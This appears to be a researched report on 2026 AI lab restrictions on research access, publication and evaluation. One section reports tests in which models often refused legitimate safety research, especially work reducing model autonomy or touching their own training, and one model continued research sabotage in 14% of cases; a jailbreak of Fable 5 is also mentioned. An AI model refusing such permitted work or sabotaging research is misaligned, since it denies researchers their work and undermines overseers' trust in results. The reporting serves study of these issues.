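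In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers, especially senior ones. It also found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. In September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's effect on its research was in line with existing trends. But by November the company was telling investors that it had met its threshold for AI research, so the advantage of unrestricted access has probably grown.

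The limit does little to hold back Anthropic's largest rivals, because they have strong models of their own. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every workday of human labour. An agent's workday may achieve less than a person's, so research did not necessarily go four times as fast. But OpenAI evidently did not need Fable 5 to automate much of its work.

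The limit matters more to academics, nonprofits and small companies that have no comparable model. Some small developers may be as careless as Anthropic fears. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* complained that too many organisations were starting projects on self-improving AI that disclosed little about safety and relied heavily on existing models. But the limit also affects researchers who publish their work and check other people's. Lambert argues that science depends on independent checking and can't advance inside a single company.

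Howard proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. The lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, and everyone else would have access to it. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing "by definition". The agreement would slow the leader, but a close competitor could use the leader's model to overtake it and advance the frontier again. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the leader kept its promise.

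### Safety or competition

Lambert thought the hidden limit was "far more about maintaining their competitive position" than about safety. Anthropic's wording gives this some support. A heading in the system card calls the limits "competitive use safeguards". *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the biology category as requests that could enable biological harm, but the LLM development category as requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict.

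There is also evidence of a safety motive. In February, four months before the launch, Anthropic wrote in a risk report about the danger of accelerating careless developers. The filter is also much narrower than the terms of service, which ban using Claude to develop any competing product. This is weaker evidence, because a company worried about competition would also care most about frontier models. Mowshowitz thought the motive might be a mixture of safety and competition.

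A more useful test is whom Anthropic exempts. If its main worry is careless developers, it could give vetted academics and careful labs unrestricted access. Lambert asked for such a programme. In September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 listed verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity but none for AI research. The omission suggests competition plays a part, although it may be harder to judge how safely an AI developer works than to confirm that someone works at a hospital laboratory.

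### The limit in late 2026

Fable 5.1 and 5.2 still have the visible filter. Anthropic says on its help page that the filter covers "a narrow set" of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. Kernels are low-level programs that carry out a chip's calculations, so including them fits the concern about adversaries' hardware. Anthropic no longer lists pretraining pipelines among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive. The fallback model is now Opus 5, and users can report mistakes.

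Anthropic says LLM development had one of the lowest false positive rates of any category as of September, so it charges for blocked requests in this category, as it does in biology. But requests to help build frontier models are rare, so even with a low false positive rate, many of the blocks could be mistakes. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to calculate how many are, and it warns developers that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter.

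Anthropic appears to be the only one of the three largest American labs to have announced a filter of this kind. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that terms banning the use of a model to build competing systems are standard across the industry, but such terms don't block requests. OpenAI also has thresholds for AI research, but it expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from the dangerous capabilities it tracks. Google might eventually introduce a similar filter because of its own thresholds for AI research.

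### Models that decline safety research

Even without a filter, a model may refuse to help with safety research. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested four models as research assistants: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5. None of them sabotaged the research, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 frequently refused tasks they called inappropriate or concerning. Models often declined to help with research that would reduce a model's autonomy, or to contribute directly to their own training or deployment.

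These refusals affect work that safety researchers particularly need. For example, someone studying how to keep an AI agent under control may have to reduce its autonomy. The models were probably reacting to how the work sounded, much as the biology filters seem to react to alarming vocabulary.

Newer models refuse less often. In the institute's tests before its release, Mythos 5 never fully refused to help with safety research. It partly refused in 7.2% of cases, compared with 14.6% for Mythos Preview, 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 18.1% for Opus 4.7. In Anthropic's own test, which used short coding requests with a clear safety purpose, Mythos 5 again refused least often. Fable 5 refused slightly more often, probably because of its extra filters. But counting refusals can't detect a deliberately weakened answer, so this result doesn't show whether the hidden limit affected safety research.

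The institute also found sabotage, which is harder to notice than a refusal. It placed models partway through tasks in which an AI had already begun to undermine the research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for each of the two Opus models. Mythos 5 never started sabotage itself in the institute's other tests, and the institute was unsure what the 14% result implied for ordinary use. Still, if a model refuses a task, the researcher can try another model, but undetected sabotage could end up in the published results.

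### Harm feared and harm shown

In June, critics mostly described harm they expected. But researchers did hesitate to use Fable 5, which probably delayed some work. On Lambert's post, a researcher who builds language models for genomes wrote that they wouldn't "even try" to talk to Fable 5. Either the biology filter or the limit on AI research could explain that decision.

When the visible filter stops a request, how much the user loses depends on how hard the task is. According to figures Anthropic published at launch, Fable 5 solved 95% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and Opus 4.8 solved 88.6%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, another programming test, Fable 5 passed 30.2% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore makes little difference to a researcher with a routine problem, but one with a very difficult problem might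 be half as likely to get a working answer. The user with the doubtful mathematics was happy with the work after the switch and wouldn't have known about the change without the notice.

The clearest documented damage is to independent testing of Fable 5, but much of it came from filters other than the limits on AI research. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ProgramBench was the worst-affected test, with a fallback rate of 100%. In that test, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, and Anthropic says its hacking filter blocks that kind of task.

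There appears to be no public count of AI research projects that the limit has delayed, weakened or stopped. Such a count would be harder to make because a government order later suspended access to Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to the limit. Only Anthropic could identify which of Fable 5's answers the limit weakened while it was still hidden.

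## Verified access for researchers, and what it leaves out

A filter works only from the text of a request. Verified access adds what the developer can learn about the person. The developer vets people or organisations and gives those it approves a model with fewer restrictions. The process usually has four steps:

1. The applicant proves who they are and, in many schemes, that they belong to an institution.
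2. They describe the work they want to do.
3. The institution agrees to security measures and, for biology, to controls against misuse by its own staff.
4. The developer loosens some filters for approved users and continues to monitor them.

Verifying researchers works well for long projects because each person goes through the check once, while a filter can make a new mistake at every step. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 biologists and ten people with harmful plans want access to an unfiltered model. If the checks admit 70% of the biologists and 10% of the others, 7,000 biologists can work without interruption, but one person with harmful plans also gets access. The other 3,000 biologists still have to work with the filter.

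Such checks are least effective against a trained scientist with a real post. The five worrying cases in biology that Anthropic disclosed in September involved scientists, some of whom might have passed. That is a good reason to monitor people after approving them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps data from Mythos, the less filtered version of Fable, for 30 days. This could prevent a hospital laboratory from using Mythos if it isn't allowed to let patients' data leave its systems. Anthropic is building an alternative that monitors data in the customer's own storage.

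### Cybersecurity

Security researchers look for flaws in software so that someone can fix them, and criminals look for the same flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Anthropic has offered two ways around them. Project Glasswing gives Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and Anthropic at one point extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The Cyber Verification Program takes applications from security professionals more widely, and has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to attack a system.

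| Tier | Main work allowed | Who can apply | Users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None set |

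Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. All tiers forbid extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that even approved users will sometimes be blocked by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

A two-day wait is short, and Defense Access covers much of what defenders do, but the rules are more restrictive for people who study attacks. Freelance vulnerability researchers can't get the tier that covers writing exploits. A small testing firm without an established accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from company teams, testing firms and government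 teams, but not from university groups that study exploits. Such a group can apply as an organisation, but it would have to do so under a category that doesn't quite fit.

OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for security work. In June it updated a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI launched a partner programme that lets vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers' systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work and doesn't yet approve products that let customers instruct the model themselves.

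Researchers outside these schemes have gained some freedom too. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the model, Anthropic claims that its new cybersecurity safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". The announcement later says that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because some interventions are correct. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in software.

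Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times and the new one intervenes 40 times on the same work. If 35 of the 60 interventions that no longer happen were on requests to look for flaws, better accuracy explains only the other 25. Programmers checking their own code benefit either way. But Fable 5.1 still sends break-in tests, exploit writing, and searches for flaws in compiled programs to weaker models, so people who do only that work may have noticed no improvement.

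### Biology

Biologists waited longer for verified access. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it planned to give selected researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. On 27 August, 79 days later, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, but didn't say how many. The scheme, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program, was still invite-only in early September, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through it. Approval loosens only the biology limits, so a computational biologist's code can still set off the hacking filter.

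OpenAI has several schemes for biology:

- Trusted Access for Biology Research gives vetted organisations the use of OpenAI's ordinary models for biological work.
- GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models for the life sciences. Its Discovery tier covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, and its Research tier offers stronger models to fewer organisations.
- A special access programme gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects. It still blocks help with weapons, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

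The conditions apply mainly to the institution. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, it must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for threats from insiders. It must also report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. For the special access programme, OpenAI also considers the institution's biosafety controls. A pharmaceutical company probably has all this already, but a five-person laboratory may not.

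Large companies also got access first. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to business customers in the United States in April, and was already working with firms such as Amgen and Moderna, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Eligible organisations elsewhere got access on 11 September, nearly five months later.

For a protein designer, the looser limits may matter more than the stronger model. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, but the public can't use it that way. On a broader test of scientific research tasks, the filters made little difference. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with them, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Verification therefore makes little difference to most scientists, though it matters a great deal in a few fields.

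### A doctoral student in immunology

A hypothetical doctoral student at an American university pays for personal Claude and ChatGPT accounts and wants help designing an antibody that binds to a flu protein. Fable 5.2 will probably pass the request to a weaker model, so the student looks for a verified access scheme.

| Scheme | Can the student apply alone? | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
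| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Unclear | Mythos with looser biology limits |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Yes, if they do security work | No change to the biology limits |
| Anthropic's team plan for scientists | No, the head of the laboratory registers | Free or cheaper subscriptions, with the biology limits unchanged |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | No, someone with authority to represent the institution applies | OpenAI's ordinary models for approved biology research |
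| OpenAI's Rosalind Academic Plan | No, the head of the laboratory applies | GPT-Rosalind in ChatGPT and Codex |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | No, an approved researcher invites them | A free workspace without GPT-Rosalind |
| OpenAI's special access programme | No, the institution asks its account representative | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects |

Eligibility is hardest to predict for Anthropic's biology scheme. The company offers Mythos to "vetted individuals and organizations" but describes the scheme as being for "life sciences professionals", which may or may not include doctoral students.

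The student's best route is probably the Academic Plan, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes as open to laboratories at US universities. The student needs a supervisor willing to apply. If the university already has an enterprise agreement with OpenAI, the request must go through that agreement, which brings in an administrator who may not know the student. The plan also excludes API access, so the student could discuss one antibody in ChatGPT but couldn't have the laboratory's software send the model thousands of sequences overnight.

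ChatGPT for Academic Researchers is easier to join but doesn't solve the problem. Only faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years can apply (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*). Each approved researcher can invite up to four students or collaborators from the same institution (University of Oklahoma, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*).

The student would have a worse chance of getting access at a university in Taiwan, where the Academic Plan isn't available. The university would need an enterprise or business agreement with OpenAI to request GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations, though it said it was working with the government to admit foreign partners quickly.

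An independent biologist has fewer options still. All of OpenAI's biology schemes require people to apply on behalf of an organisation they belong to. Anthropic lets independent security researchers verify themselves with a passport and a phone, which shows that a company can check individuals. Biology may justify more caution, because a photo ID proves who someone is but not whether they have a safe laboratory. That concern doesn't apply to a bioinformatician who works only with published data and has no laboratory.

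### The withdrawal of June 2026

Approved users can also lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with them. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. It cut off everyone, including Americans. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* that cutting off everyone had been the government's real goal.

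The government acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*) that the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams write these routinely. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work.

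Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. They argued that the restrictions could slow the people who find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Stamos thought the order set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". He also said that what Amazon found did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. If so, withdrawing two models would have given little protection.

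The government had a case too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get around Fable 5's safeguards, the public was exposed to the danger Anthropic wanted to avoid. Anthropic replied that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and that Fable's safeguards were better than any before them. The strength of the government's case depends on how much the jailbreak unlocked, and Moussouris's account suggests it didn't unlock very much.

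The ban ended within weeks. When Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research app, Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the government had lifted the export controls and that Anthropic was about to restore Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) dates the launch to 30 June, so the models were offline for about 18 days. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved.

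The direct loss to research was probably small for most users. Few projects could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and the order did not cover Anthropic's older models. Biologists lost almost nothing, because Fable 5's filter was already blocking nearly all their questions. Vetted security teams had more to lose. Mozilla had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which it fixed in one version of its Firefox browser. That result shows how useful such a model can be to defenders, but not how many flaws they missed in June.

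The damage to trust may last longer. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, feared that the order would discourage people from relying on American companies and push them towards Chinese ones. Swire added that weaker defences at European banks would also hurt the United States, since attackers can reach American systems through a foreign partner.

The government imposed this limit and Anthropic opposed it, so the lost 18 days are not evidence of whether AI companies are too cautious. Government and company limits have since become harder to separate, because the US government helps Anthropic enrol life scientists and review applications for Specialized Access. If Anthropic turns down a laboratory in Germany, the laboratory may never learn whether the company or the US government objected.

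### Who counts as a researcher

Verification gives companies a power that universities, funders and professional bodies used to share. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as helping to decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Both companies can end a customer's access at their sole discretion. An institution that joins OpenAI's biology scheme must also cover certain costs if a third party makes a claim over misuse of the institution's access. A university's lawyers may take months to accept that condition.

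A university also needs an OpenAI service agreement to join the special access programme, however good its biosafety record. The reason may be partly practical, since a contract gives OpenAI a way to enforce its conditions. But the requirement can make a well-run laboratory with little money look less trustworthy than a rich one.

A public body could set common standards so that scientists prove their credentials once instead of separately to each company. Helen Toner, who wants neither industry nor government to have full control over advanced AI, told Axios that the United States needs "a technically capable government agency" to examine companies' models and risk management. Toner wasn't proposing that the agency license scientists, but its expertise would make it a natural candidate for that role. After June, foreign researchers might reasonably prefer to risk dealing with the companies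 instead.

Verification also makes published results harder to check. Suppose a team with Mythos 5.2 designs a protein in ten steps and publishes its method. A second team repeats the work with Fable 5.2, and the filter passes three of the steps to a weaker model. If the second protein fails, the original finding may be wrong, or the weaker model may have made a mistake. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record the exact model, the time and every switch to a weaker one. With that record, the second team can see which steps the weaker model handled, but it can't repeat them properly unless Anthropic approves the team too.

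## Limits on publishing and sharing findings

If a lab keeps an experiment secret, outside researchers can't check it even when they have the same model. Managers at AI labs review papers before researchers submit them, and can ask for cuts, delay a paper or block its publication. A lab can also restrict which of its own staff know about work in progress.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a way to train models with a third less computing power. The draft paper might go to a manager, a lawyer and the team behind the lab's main product. They could let the researcher publish everything, let them publish the result without the method, or block publication until a rival has found the same method.

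### Why labs withhold methods

A company can't recall a method it has published, though it can tighten a filter or shut down a model on its own servers. Anyone with enough chips can use the method, including developers who take no precautions. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. It does publish safety research. A purely commercial lab would probably adopt a similar rule to stop rivals from copying its methods, so the policy alone doesn't show whether Anthropic cares more about slowing capabilities progress or protecting its methods.

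A lab can still use a method it doesn't publish. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks both published and secret AI research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026).

Some people concerned about safety therefore want much more openness. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI together. Roughly anything that one AI researcher could see would be public, and the two countries could then agree to ban research that looked too dangerous. Openness on that scale depends on the power to impose bans, because without it the least careful developers could use any dangerous method that others discovered.

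How much secrecy harms science depends on the kind of finding. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a tweet that he had used Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, notes that the announcement came without a preprint. Other mathematicians could still check the result, because a counterexample is a specific calculation. But if a lab claims to have halved the cost of training, outsiders need to know the method to test the claim or improve on the result.

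### Google DeepMind's tighter review

On 1 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary of the report in joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, researchers had to convince several people that a paper was worth publishing, and the company could hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that management refused to publish some papers, including comparisons that made Gemini models look bad.

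DeepMind replied that the rules saved researchers wasted effort by making clear early on which work they could publish. It said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

Competition is the best-supported motive for the embargo. The scientists said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, and DeepMind defended them by referring to balancing research with strategic and competitive interests, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The fixed length of the delay also fits this motive. A six-month lead is valuable to a company competing with OpenAI, but a training method that would help a careless developer today would still help one six months later, unless somebody used the time to prepare defences.

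Reputation better explains the blocked comparisons with rival models. DeepMind reportedly stopped a paper that showed Gemini's weaknesses against GPT-4, although the paper contained nothing an attacker could obviously use. DeepMind does allow some awkward work to be released. 404 Media reported on a paper in which Alexander Lerchner, a senior scientist at DeepMind, argued that no AI system will ever be conscious, which seemed to conflict with how AI companies' chief executives talk about their technology. That conclusion is less embarrassing for DeepMind than results showing that a competitor's product works better.

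The case of one blocked paper, which revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, is inconclusive. The *Financial Times*' sources suggested that DeepMind feared looking hostile. DeepMind said it follows responsible disclosure, which means telling the affected company about a flaw and giving it time to fix it before publishing. That would be a legitimate security reason to delay the paper, but not to block it permanently.

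A current DeepMind researcher told a newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. In that 2017 paper, Google researchers described the design behind today's language models. If Google had kept it secret, other people would probably have found something similar eventually, but academics and startups would have started later. Google would also have kept to itself a technique that made its competitors rich. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said Google had patented parts of the technology and nobody had paid for it.

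Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of Iris.ai, a startup that builds AI tools for science, doubted that DeepMind would now release a project like AlphaFold so readily. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and is widely used by biologists. Her company benefits from open research, and the reported embargo applied to generative AI, so her fear may be exaggerated for biology. Reassigning researchers can also reduce what a lab publishes. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* found that Google had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work within a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. If they now do less research of that kind, DeepMind will publish less of it even if it doesn't block any papers.

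### What paper counts can show

DeepMind's hundreds of papers a year don't rule out suppression. For instance, a lab might publish 400 papers a year, 100 of them on generative AI. If it blocks 60 of those and its other teams publish 60 more, the total is still 400.

A fixed publication delay lowers annual paper counts only temporarily. If a team finishes ten papers a month and the lab starts holding each one for six months, 60 papers appear in the first year instead of 120. From the second year on, the count is back to 120, although every paper still comes out six months late. Someone looking only at annual totals would wrongly conclude that the team's research had fallen by half and then fully recovered.

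The largest recent count of AI companies' publications covers "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion. John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who studies how science is done, and his colleagues counted the journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked at one of the 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half of the companies had none. The rest had 2,077 in total, and in 2025 unicorns accounted for only about one in a thousand AI papers worldwide. OpenAI received nearly 40% of the citations to these papers, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers.

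Ioannidis asked how anyone could otherwise tell whether these companies' claims are true and reproducible. He had raised the same question about Theranos, the blood-testing company later found to have committed fraud. But a company that publishes nothing hasn't necessarily suppressed anything. Many unicorns build products and may do little research worth publishing, and many of OpenAI's 4,500 employees aren't researchers. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas pointed out that drug companies can protect a published discovery with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosing one.

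The count also misses a lot of published work, because Ioannidis and his colleagues didn't track blog posts or technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face said that AI companies increasingly release their findings in these forms because peer review can take months or years. Ghosh thinks it matters less where a company publishes than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work. The study also leaves out Google DeepMind, the lab with the best-documented publication limits, because it covers only private startups.

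In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, more than Microsoft or Stanford, according to an analysis by the startup Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted. If that share has since fallen, DeepMind may be holding papers back, or other labs may just have improved. To detect suppression, a researcher would have to track one lab's papers by subject before and after a rule changed, and adjust for how many people worked on each subject.

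### OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites data on the jobs AI might replace as an example of such research. Four people familiar with the matter told WIRED that this reluctance was linked to at least two departures from the economics team (beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*).

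OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope and that its economists still published rigorous analysis. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to the summary in Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*.

Reputation is the obvious motive in this case, along with the fear that such findings would encourage regulation. Safety and security don't explain it, because a forecast of job losses wouldn't help an attacker or show a competitor how to build a better model. An innocent explanation is that employment forecasts are very uncertain, and a company whose forecasts make headlines has reason to check them carefully. That explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI checked good news just as carefully, such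 as a finding that ChatGPT saves workers an hour a day. The public evidence doesn't show whether it does, and when managers discourage a study at the planning stage, there is no rejected draft to examine.

Fortune (2024) reports that Altman had earlier clashed with Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. The paper came out anyway because Toner worked at a university research centre and Altman had no say over its publications, a protection that OpenAI's own economists don't have.

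### Compartments inside OpenAI

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had introduced "information tenting". Under this system, staff can see sensitive algorithms and new products only if they work on the project, according to *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025). They must first be formally "read in", and even senior employees can't discuss a project they haven't joined. OpenAI used tenting while developing its o1 reasoning model. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

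Restricting what teams within a lab can tell each other can waste work without outsiders noticing. Two teams may spend a month on the same bug because neither can ask the other about it. These restrictions can also hamper safety research, because a safety researcher can't study how a new training method goes wrong without knowing that a colleague has found it.

The stated motive was security against corporate espionage. OpenAI reportedly sped up the changes after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model that January (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Restricting what employees can share with each other wouldn't have prevented that, because any customer can collect a model's answers. Such restrictions are a better defence against spies,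 careless talk and staff who leave for a competitor.

Protecting algorithms from theft can also serve safety, but OpenAI's rules covered unreleased products too, which suggests a commercial purpose. The company declined to comment publicly, and the evidence doesn't show how much each motive contributed. The motives behind the clearance levels Anthropic planned in 2024 are similarly hard to separate.

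### When labs withhold safety findings

Many critics complain that labs publish too little about the dangers of their own models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public "preview" in 2025 but took three weeks to publish a safety report, which was only six pages long. That August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and said the report lacked detail on outside testing, according to Fortune (2025). Google also wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing. A DeepMind spokesperson said the company stood by its testing and reporting.

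This delay has no obvious safety reason. Google could have published the report on launch day without the details useful to attackers. It may have been rushing to release the model, or it may have wanted to hide bad results, and the late report doesn't show which.

In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies were worried that evaluators working in their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

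Until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when the cuts were large.

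On 15 October, Anthropic announced that METR staff had begun working with access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make all safety-relevant information public because some would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can still require METR to cut certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

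These categories overlap. For example, an evaluator might find that a lab's monitoring misses a third of one kind of attack because the lab runs it on only some of its chips. Publishing that figure would help attackers, embarrass the lab and reveal to competitors how it uses its computing power. The lab could remove the figure for any of these reasons and truthfully say that it would help attackers. OpenAI lets evaluators mention large cuts, so readers at least know that something is missing. It would be better if evaluators could also say whether the missing part had affected their conclusion.

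### Contracts that ban criticism

In November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that some DeepMind employees in Britain had signed contracts that forbade them from ever criticising Google. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), they found the clauses after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had left over Google's military work, told the BBC she would ignore hers. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion about the clauses. One told the *Post* that the public often has no way to learn about possible harms except from employees, and another thought that even an unenforceable clause was there "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins (2026), *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

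Google said it doesn't apply the ban to former employees, has dropped the lifetime part from new contracts, and lets staff raise safety concerns internally. Employees want that part removed from old contracts too, so they don't have to rely on the company's word. British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, but a researcher would have to work out beforehand whether a particular warning qualified.

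The clearest motive for a ban on criticism is to protect reputation. The ban covers remarks that reveal no secrets or dangerous methods, so neither security nor safety requires it. Nobody knows how many warnings it has prevented, and Google hasn't disclosed how many people the old wording still binds.

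## How people in different roles experience the limits

Staff at AI labs encounter different limits depending on their jobs. A researcher who trains models may have to wait while a training run is paused, and an economist may have to rewrite a paper. Staff also disagree about whether the limits are too strict or too weak. In July 2026, over 1,300 lab employees signed a statement about a kind of limit that doesn't exist yet.

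### The statement *Pacing the Frontier*

Employees of competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so they asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

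The signatories asked for a way to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

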